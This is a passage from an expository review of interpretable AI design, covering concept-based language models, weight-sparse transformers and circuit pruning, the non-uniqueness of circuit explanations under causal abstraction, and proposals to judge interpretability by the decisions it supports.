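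### Whether the accuracy trade-off is an artefact of design

Barbiero and colleagues go much further, stating that their language models match opaque ones "without making any compromise on interpretability" and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design.

But the accurate predictions come from the concept part and the residual together, and users can't read the residual, so the combined model is not interpretable by the paper's test. The paper's example of a model that fails the dependence condition is z₁ + z₂ + z₃, where the concepts are z₁ and z₂. Adding a residual, z₃, to a model that passes, z₁ + z₂, produces the same function. Training the two parts separately does not change the sum, so its violation is still 1/3.

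In its comparison of methods, the group nevertheless counts the design with the isolated residual, but not the one with the free residual, as satisfying the dependence condition by design. This makes sense only if the classification applies to the concept part. The corresponding accuracy is then also the concept part's, and that part's perplexity is in the range of the concepts-only model's, over ten times the opaque model's.

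The paper's theory also explains why some loss is unavoidable. In terms of mutual information,

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where Z is the input, C the concepts, Ŷ the prediction of the interpretable part and Y the correct output. Concepts computed from the input can't contain more information about the answer than the input does, and a prediction computed from the concepts can't contain more than they do. If the concepts leave out something relevant, a model that uses only the concepts will have less information than one that uses the whole input. A larger vocabulary may reduce the loss, but it gives the user more to follow. No loss need occur when a short list of concepts is enough, which may be why the knee X-ray model was as accurate as an ordinary network.

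The group answers that the residual takes nothing away from the interpretable model. Anyone can switch it off and have the model they would have had without it, and changing a concept still has the expected effect when it is on. In this sense, full accuracy and interpretability do exist in the same model. This is a fair defence of the design, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. A user who wants to know why the model wrote a particular sentence must choose between an explanation of part of the prediction, with the residual on, and a complete explanation of a much worse model, with it off.

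*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* deals with this more openly. Its definition of an interpretable model requires the concepts to account for at least a stated fraction of each prediction, and requires the designer to report the rest. Meeting this definition does not mean that a person can understand the whole model. A doctor could use such a report to decide whether to rely on the concepts, and might do so if they account for 95% of a score but not if they account for 30%.

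The isolated model had 6.02 million parameters, 43% more than the opaque model's 4.21 million, so some of its accuracy in the comparison may come from its size. Both models are also tiny, and a residual that works for children's stories might not work as well for legal or medical text.

Steerling-8B provides evidence at a larger scale. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of open models of similar size, although their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company's researchers also trained models of increasing size and found that adding concepts caused a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. This makes it more plausible that companies could afford to build such models. But Steerling-8B also relies on unnamed concepts and a residual, so its scores don't show how well the model would do with only its 33,000 named concepts.

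### Tests with people

Barbiero and colleagues say that user studies could in principle refute the claim that a person can predict or steer a model on new inputs, but they report no experiments with people. Their language models satisfy the condition on form because each token's score is a linear, weighted sum of concepts. But each sum has 623 terms, and there is a separate sum for each of 2,000 tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that human reasoning is limited.

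The Steerling-8B researchers tested the names of their concepts. For 100 concepts, they showed nine people the words that occurred unusually often in passages labelled with each one. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72.

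So people generally think the names fit the labelled passages, but the labels themselves may be less reliable. When the labelling model assigned concepts to passages it had not seen in training, another language model rated the concepts' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average. No one in the study used the concepts to predict what Steerling-8B would write, or changed a concept to see whether the text changed as they expected.

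## Weight-sparse transformers: designing for small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models so that each simple behaviour would depend on a small circuit, meaning a small subset of the network's components that suffices for that behaviour. They started from circuit size, which they could count. Unlike the designers of Steerling-8B, who chose a vocabulary of concepts and trained a model to use it, they named no concepts in advance. They also offered no general definition of interpretability.

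In an ordinary (dense) network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and seems to do several unrelated jobs. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues reasoned that giving each neuron only a few connections would limit this spreading.

### Forcing most weights to zero

The models are small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on Python code. After every training step, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping half the weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 would set the last two to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. The models start dense, and the share of weights kept usually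 shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

A doctor can read all of a sparse medical score with five terms, but even a very sparse transformer may have millions of nonzero weights, so the researchers look at one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. For example, one task is to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and another is to close a list with one bracket or two.

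A second round of training finds the circuit for a task by learning which nodes to switch off while the weights stay fixed. A node is a single neuron or channel through which a layer reads, writes or passes information, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A switched-off node is held at its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. The goal is to find the smallest set of nodes that keeps the task loss at 0.15, roughly the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 86%.

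The measure of interpretability is the number of edges left in each circuit, averaged across tasks using the geometric mean. Circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges would average 100. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this is a functionally-grounded evaluation because it involves no users.

### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. If the code so far is `print('hello`, the model has to choose the closing mark.

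In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign shows the type of mark.

The next step happens in layer 10, in an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The first neuron's signal determines where the head copies from, and the second neuron's signal is what it copies. The head therefore copies from the opening mark rather than from "hello", and the negative value there raises the probability of a single mark at the end of the text.

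These few parts still do the task almost perfectly with the rest of the network switched off. Deleting only the circuits badly damaged performance across the tasks. One node in the quotation circuit also kept its meaning over the whole training set. Its value was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers say they picked that example because it was unusually clean.

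A circuit for counting brackets gave a better test of understanding. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate a nested list from a flat one. But two in 100 tokens average only 0.02, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error on these lists. Gao and colleagues also made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand.

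This is prediction on unseen inputs, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition requires, although the model's designers made the predictions. As in the apartment-price study, experts used a model's visible workings to find its faults. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, including the bracket circuit, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. They had chosen all three because they looked simple.

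### Circuit size, capability and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

For a model of fixed total size, zeroing more weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. Spreading 1,000 nonzero weights evenly over 500 neurons instead of 100 gives each neuron two instead of ten. The wider model also has more ways to arrange its connections.

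The team had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this as a challenge. Longer training usually improved predictions but made circuits larger.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its block-multiplying units and about 60 trillion on its other units. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will train a frontier model this way. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns that larger dense models share.

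### Reaching models that already exist

The team also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activity at each layer of one model into activity in the other. A computation that starts in one model and crosses to the other should still end with the dense model's prediction.

In one test, the dense model read a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers took the sparse model's channel for quotation type, worked out how it would change if the mark were single, and applied that change to the dense model through the bridge. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used hand-picked channels in a four-layer model, so they show only that the approach can work.

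Later researchers modified existing models directly. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained a model with seven billion parameters until it used only 0.44% of its attention connections between tokens. Its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models and tasks they studied, circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each of 48 weight matrices in GPT-2 Small with a product of two sparse ones. After some retraining, the resulting model had a loss of 3.44. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45 and needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 21 million for the replacement. The amount of training needed to get a sparse model may therefore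 be less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2025, at least for studying models of this size.

The edge counts in these papers are not comparable. An edge in Gao's circuits is one weight. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) retrains a model to concentrate one behaviour in fewer connections, and its edges join whole components such as attention heads, each of which contains thousands of weights. A circuit with 13 edges could therefore be 13 weights that a person can sketch by hand, or it could leave a great deal of arithmetic inside each component unexplained.

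### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The most damaging criticism concerns the pruning. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then pruned the model for a nonsense task it had never learned, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". Switching off the right combination of nodes can evidently create a behaviour as well as isolate one the model already has.

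Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. Every sentence in the pruning data had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on this shortcut. Yet pruning often produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on those sentences. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to women's names in the pruned model but to men's names in the original.

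Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which might have given more faithful circuits. Drori chose zeros because they made circuits smaller. With averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. A researcher who judged the methods by circuit size would therefore have picked the one that may be less faithful. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. The bracket predictions are some protection against unfaithful circuits, since they came true in the unpruned model.

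### What an edge count omits

A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges. The count is the same whether the neuron detects quotation marks or an arbitrary mixture of spaces, digits and the letter q.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights can be interpreted. They deleted a weight, had a language model write a short rule for where the deletion mattered, and tested the rule on new text. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao's model passed reliably, as did 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

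Sparsity therefore seems to make individual weights much easier to describe, but about 85% of the sampled weights in Gao's model still lack a reliable short description. Passing also shows fairly little, because the rule describes when a weight matters and may not explain what it does there.

Gao and colleagues found a conflict between circuit size and another sign of simplicity, which is whether "on" and "off" are enough to describe each node. They tested this by replacing every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch. Allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made this replacement work less well, though the results were noisy. A designer who minimises edges may therefore get a smaller circuit whose parts each take longer to explain.

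Circuit size also doesn't account for who needs to understand the circuit. A circuit with nine edges may be simple to an OpenAI researcher but baffling to the programmer whose code the model is completing. Researchers could validate the proxy, as Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend, by giving people circuits of different sizes and asking them to predict the model's mistakes, but none of these studies did so.

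### The case for a proxy and the case against it

A comparison table in *The Standard Interpretable Model* shows weight-sparse transformers satisfying none of the paper's three symmetries. Barbiero and colleagues explain that sparse weights constrain how a model computes but not what its components mean. Nothing in the training ties a channel to a word or makes the output depend only on concepts a person shares.

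The verdict is correct by the table's rules but less informative than it seems. Logistic regression and decision trees also get no credit on any symmetry, because they assume that their inputs already match the user's concepts. The verdict on the third symmetry is also debatable, because sparse training restricts the form of the model, though nobody has shown that a particular user can reason with the restricted form.

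In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends working from imperfect measures. He accepts that nobody has a flawless definition of full understanding, but points out that AI developers have made rapid progress without a good definition of general intelligence. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can think of, so he would use weaker tests now and replace them as methods improve. Elsewhere he calls having to train new models a downside of the sparse approach, but he tolerates it because the resulting circuits are clean. On this view, sparse models are for researchers to study and don't need to be understandable to customers.

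Senthil Kumar gives a more practical reason to care about size. Proving that no part of a circuit is superfluous can require testing every subset of its edges. A computer can check the 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 edges, but a circuit with 400 edges has 2^400, which is too many to check. He tested 19 circuits that were small enough and found that 11 were exactly minimal, while the others contained edges he could remove. A small circuit may still be meaningless or only one of several that fit, but researchers can at least learn more about it.

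Barbiero and colleagues would answer that someone still has to name the parts afterwards, and do so again for each new version of the model. Such a name can turn out to be wrong, as Drori's node that switched from men's names to women's shows. Barbiero and colleagues' method avoids some of this work by fixing the vocabulary first, but that vocabulary might not have included bracket-averaging. Circuit size is the more useful guide for a researcher looking for unknown mechanisms, provided that the circuits are also tested by predictions about the unpruned model, but it is very little help to a hospital choosing a diagnostic model.

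## Experiments in which one network has many valid explanations

A researcher who finds a small circuit that can do a network's job may conclude that this is how the network works. That assumes no other circuit would pass the same tests. If several would, explaining the network is ill-posed in Hadamard's sense, because the solution is not unique. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the stated criteria allow only one explanation.

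### An exclusive-or network with two explanations

Even a network with four internal units can have two explanations that pass the same test. The network below takes two inputs, A and B, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It adds the values of the units for "at least one", "only A" and "only B", subtracts the value of the unit for "both", and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.

| A | B | At least one | Both | Only A | Only B | Total |
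|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching off "only A" and "only B" lowers the total in the middle rows from 2 to 1 but changes no answers. The remaining circuit computes "at least one, and not both". Switching off the other two units instead also changes no answers, and the remaining circuit computes "only A, or only B". Both formulas are correct and both circuits have two units, so circuit size gives no reason to prefer one.

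### Searching every circuit

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive-or. They tried two strategies for finding explanations, one starting from circuits and the other from algorithms.

Starting from circuits, the researchers ran each part of the network by itself and kept the 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A reading was valid if applying the gate to the translated inputs always gave the translated value of the neuron. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in all.

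Starting from algorithms, the researchers took a formula for exclusive-or and looked for neurons that held its intermediate values. They tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 ways to place them, with at least one perfect placement for each formula.

In another of their exclusive-or networks, one neuron's activity is highest when neither input is on, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. If activity above −0.003 counts as "on", the neuron computes "not both". If only activity above 0.321 counts, it computes "neither". A neighbouring neuron has the same three levels, so either neuron can be read as computing "not both" and the other as computing "neither", and both explanations are valid.

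The counts exaggerate the disagreement. In that second network, four of 56 candidate formulas had a perfect placement, but all four use the same two facts, whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is. One formula is "not both, and at least one" and another is "not (both or neither)". They differ only in which state of each neuron counts as "on". The more important problem is that a single formula could occupy different neurons, so someone who wanted to edit the network would not know which ones to change.

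The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

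### Causal abstraction

The algorithm-first search relies on causal abstraction, a theory Marconato and colleagues also drew on. Under this theory, an algorithm explains a network if swapping matched internal values changes the outputs of both in the same way.

Take the school method for adding two-digit numbers, which carries a 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9. A researcher who thinks a language model uses this method can test it in four steps:

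1. Choose the part of the model that supposedly holds the carry.
2. Run the model on 18 + 11, where there is no carry, and record the activity of that part.
3. Run the model on 27 + 64, where there is a carry, but replace the activity of that part with the recording.
4. Compare the answer with the algorithm's. With its carry deleted, the school method gives 81 instead of 91, so the model should also give 81.

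The share of swaps on which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

This test is stricter than checking whether a circuit works alone. If the main input to the four-unit network is A = 1, B = 0, and we replace the values of "at least one" and "both" with those from A = 0, B = 0, the formula "at least one, and not both" gives 0. The network still outputs 1 because "only A" is still on. The formula and the network disagree on four of the 16 pairs of inputs, so the formula's accuracy is 75%. The formula "only A, or only B" is also 75% accurate. An explanation that includes all four units matches the network on every swap.

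*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same Grenoble laboratory as the exhaustive searches, proves a similar result for a network that copies its input along two routes. If an explanation only has to account for the network's outputs, either route is a complete explanation. If it must also account for what happens when someone changes one route, the only correct explanation includes both. The routes in this example were known in advance, but finding the interventions that separate rival explanations in a large network is an open problem.

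### Mappings that match any network to any algorithm

A large network rarely stores a variable, such as the carry in an addition problem, in one neuron. Researchers therefore use a mapping that converts a layer's activity into a new set of variables. They swap the value of one variable, then reverse the mapping to recover the layer's activity with that change. The simplest mappings are rotations, which mix the neurons' values in fixed proportions. More complicated mappings can bend the space of activities in almost any reversible way.

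The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* about unrestricted mappings, which can match any network to any algorithm for its task, rests on five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one after another, as with finite texts.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
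- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

These are all plausible for a modern language model, except perhaps the last. The theorem holds because a layer that distinguishes every input works as a record of the input. A complicated enough mapping can recover the input from that record, run the algorithm itself and treat the result as one of the network's variables. After a swap, it can set the activity to whatever makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The mapping is then doing the computation, much as an unrestricted translation does under the 2025 definition of Barbiero and colleagues.

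The researchers then trained such mappings on Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Powerful mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers. With the largest model, of 410 million parameters, an eight-layer mapping scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Accuracy with a linear mapping rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

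A high score is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless the mapping is simple. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the mapping's training data, apparently because the mapping had memorised facts about particular names.

### Restricting the mapping

The theorem no longer applies if we allow only linear mappings, and much of the field already works this way. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found exceptions, including small networks that store sequences non-linearly.

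Linear mappings can also find variables that the network doesn't use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. An English language model has to choose "is" after "key" and "are" after "keys". Its activity also records whether the subject is a man or a woman, which the model needs to choose pronouns. A mapping can tie the direction that records gender to the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined variable then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women. The researchers found such a mapping in a Pythia model, using a rotation and a small linear adjustment to two dimensions.

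That rule about verbs does little harm because nobody would believe it. Carrying in addition is more worrying because it is a plausible account of how a model adds. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mapping of the same kind found a "carry" that passed many swap tests. Yet deleting the two dimensions that contained it only lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model seems to add almost as well without this carry, although other parts may have compensated for the deletion.

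### Requiring explanations to generalise

Decades ago, Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem. They argued that nearly anything implements a computation if the computation only has to correspond to some sequence of physical states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the new theorem's conclusion about implementation but denies that every implementation is a good explanation. A complicated mapping does give someone control over the network, but a good explanation should also help them predict what the network will do with inputs they haven't tried.

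The paper gives the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures match, meaning that both pairs contain identical items or both contain different ones. One explanation is that she compares the items within each pair and then compares the results. If so, she should also succeed when the pictures show arrows instead of faces. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad, even if it fitted her earlier answers well.

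This is a good reason to reject the mapping that failed on new names. It is a weaker reason to reject parasite features, which also worked on held-out sentences. Those sentences were of the same kind as the training ones, so a researcher would need a more varied test to rule the features out, and couldn't tell in advance from any list of inputs whether the test was varied enough.

### Requiring explanations to be stable

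Hadamard's last condition is that a small change in the data should not cause a large change in the solution. Searches for circuits often violate this condition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that small changes to the input data or the search settings gave very different circuits, and they recommended that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are. Replacing some examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a different circuit, so *Certified Circuits* (2026) pursues formal guarantees of stability.

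Selecting circuits only for stability can favor coarse ones that explain little about any particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent across inputs, but circuits for unrelated tasks contained largely the same components. The neuron circuits differed more between tasks, but they also varied across inputs within a task.

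### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer might likewise accept any explanation that predicts how the network responds to interventions.

Whether it is safe to report only one explanation depends on how much the alternatives agree, and the results conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they were functionally interchangeable, so a researcher could report any of them and make the same predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a competent analyst could defend and found circuits that were not interchangeable, so the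 analyst's choices affect what a regulator would learn from the report.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) explains why larger models are also likely to have alternative circuits. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same result, and a small difference does not change the answer if the model scores that answer clearly above the others.

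Even interchangeable circuits can mislead someone who wants to change a network. An engineer who knew only about "at least one" and "both" in the four-unit network might delete them to remove its ability to compute exclusive-or, but the network would still get every answer right using the other circuit.

### Explanation as statistical estimation

The remaining reply is to treat an explanation as an estimate with a margin of error. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many spots, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to pass by chance.

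Interpretability methods can produce similar results from trained networks and networks with random weights. The paper tests this with BERT, an older language model, by training a simple classifier on each layer's activity to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies. The words in a review carry a good deal of information about its sentiment, and a random network preserves some of it. This kind of check takes little computation, because 20 random copies can be enough. If a trained network beats all 20, the chance of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

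The paper also defines identifiability for explanations. A researcher states which questions q an explanation e must answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure an error D. The score of an explanation is its average error,

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

and the task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has the lowest score, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. In the four-unit network, both two-unit circuits have a score of zero if the questions are only about outputs. The honest report is then that either pair of units is enough. Adding questions about swaps can rule explanations out, while removing questions never can, provided that some admissible explanation answers everything correctly.

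*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt et al., 2024) takes a more modest view. It compares an explanation to a statistic such as an average, which reduces something complicated to a few numbers that answer a particular question. An average can do this without being the one true description of a population. This view works well for questions about how outputs vary with inputs. But as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, many researchers claim that a certain component performs a certain step, and testing that claim requires intervening on the component.

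Few researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims about networks. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that made such claims, and none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify a cause. None of the papers in a larger check of 30 had one either.

### What a designer can do about it

Most of these replies are advice for someone examining a finished network. Random copies, margins of error and disclosed assumptions help that person avoid false claims. They would also show a designer that a network has many explanations, but not how to build one that has fewer.

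Restricting the mapping leads to a design rule if the designer fixes the mapping before training. In a concept bottleneck model with rounded concepts, "black wings" is assigned to a known variable with two known values, so nobody has to search for it. This removes the freedom to choose a mapping, which the theorem relies on. The names can still be wrong, since a model with swapped concepts can answer correctly. The encoder that produces the concepts may also have as many explanations as any other network.

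The exhaustive searches suggest another approach, which is to leave a network less spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. But each neuron in a network with little spare capacity may serve several roles. Gao and colleagues made their models wide and sparse to try to prevent this.

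A designer could also start from a structure with proven identifiability. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a correct high-level causal model of a system with low-rank structure, in which many small parts, such as genes or neurons, do similar work. To use this result, the designer would have to build a network that has this structure and still performs well.

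Finally, the designer can make the swap test part of training by picking an algorithm, assigning each of its variables to particular neurons, and adding a penalty whenever a swap affects the network and the algorithm differently. Because the designer chooses the algorithm and neurons before training, nobody has to infer them afterwards. Like any penalty, this one doesn't guarantee that the network will match the algorithm on new inputs. A second, unintended route to the answer could also develop in neurons that the swaps don't change, unless the penalty also covers cases where that route would preserve the old answer after a swap.

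## Judging interpretability by the decisions it supports

People who ask for an interpretable model usually have a further purpose, such as showing that a bank's loan decisions are fair. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argued that they should name that purpose and accept anything that achieves it. Interpretability is often only a means of justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and people who treat it as the goal overlook other solutions. For example, the bank could compare its approval rates for men and women with similar finances without knowing how the model works.

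Krishnan also doubted that formal definitions could help, because nobody has an adequate account of what "interpretable" means for an algorithm, and without one nobody can judge whether a technical property captures it. The same objection applies to Barbiero and colleagues' symmetries. Proving that a model satisfies them doesn't show that they are what a doctor or a regulator wanted. Barbiero and colleagues can reply that they state their premises about the user openly and that anyone may replace them. But a designer then needs a reason to prefer one set of premises, and the obvious reason is that models built on those premises serve the user's purpose better.

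In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) names two such purposes for medicine. He argues that opacity in a medical model is a problem insofar as it prevents people from ensuring that the model works on new patients, or prevents doctors from making good decisions with it. Researchers can test the first by trying the model in other hospitals, and the second by comparing doctors' diagnoses with and without it.

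Krishnan's advice is harder to follow when people can't state their purpose precisely enough to test whether a model meets it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought interpretability was needed in these cases. The pneumonia model predicted deaths well, and a hospital might not have thought to test it separately on patients with asthma. A doctor who could read the model might have noticed the problem before it harmed patients, whereas a clinical trial would have revealed it only by harming them.

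### Interpretability as one engineering tool among many

Casper (2023) gives an engineer's version of the argument in *EIS II*. In 2015, Google's image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, and Casper imagines two researchers trying to fix the error. Alice identifies the neurons and weights that seem responsible and supports her account with five types of evidence. But when a colleague edits the model based on her account, it starts classifying gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training data include very few Black people. Retraining on more representative data mostly solves the problem.

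Casper invented this ending, so the story illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it. One reader pointed out that, as of 2018, Google's actual remedy was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla.

Casper treats a circuit, a test score and a known bias in the data alike, as information that may help an engineer fix a model. He once drafted a definition of an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe something novel about a system, but he no longer cares about any particular definition. The draft excludes almost nothing, because even a test score helps people predict how a model will behave. That breadth suits his purpose, but it wouldn't help a designer choose an architecture.

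He also objects to holding interpretability methods to a lower standard than other methods. Another reader replied that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and that young technologies may deserve more leniency. This is a good reason to keep funding a method that doesn't work well yet, but not for a hospital to rely on it.

### Grading research by the action it supports

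In August 2025, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that it was an awkward time for the field, because its successes were multiplying while outsiders were sceptical or even dismissive. Orgad and colleagues think the field lacks criteria for success more than it lacks methods. They want researchers to judge interpretability work by whether it is actionable, by which they mean that it leads to new decisions outside the field.

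On their concreteness scale, a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, while exact instructions for editing a model score high. On their validation scale, an untested proposal scores low, while one with measured benefits scores high.

A 2021 study that described certain layers of a language model as a key-value memory scores low on both scales because it recommended no action. Researchers later used that idea to develop methods for editing facts stored in a model, and these methods score high on both. A low score at publication is therefore weak evidence about a study's eventual value.

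Orgad and colleagues also give researchers a checklist of steps: defining the problem they want to solve, identifying who will act on the findings, proposing a concrete action, trying it themselves, and testing it on large models and realistic data. The intended audience affects what researchers need to produce. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs a way to change the model, while an auditor needs a summary of the whole system.

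The last item on the checklist is how to measure success. A method should outperform ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across different models and settings, and leave the model's unrelated abilities intact. Its explanations should also be useful to their audience. The comparison with ordinary methods is the most demanding requirement, because interpretability researchers have often compared their methods only with one another.

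As evidence of a problem, Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability drew criticism from at least one reviewer for being insufficiently actionable. The share in the whole field could be much higher, since people who submit to such a workshop presumably think their work is actionable. But the figure may also overstate the problem, because one dissatisfied reviewer was enough to count a paper.

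A 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues found that other researchers cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas. They rarely cite a paper as the reason for a change to a model's training, architecture or evaluation. Citations may miss some influence, since an engineer can use an idea years after reading it without crediting its source.

### Comparing interpretability methods with prompting

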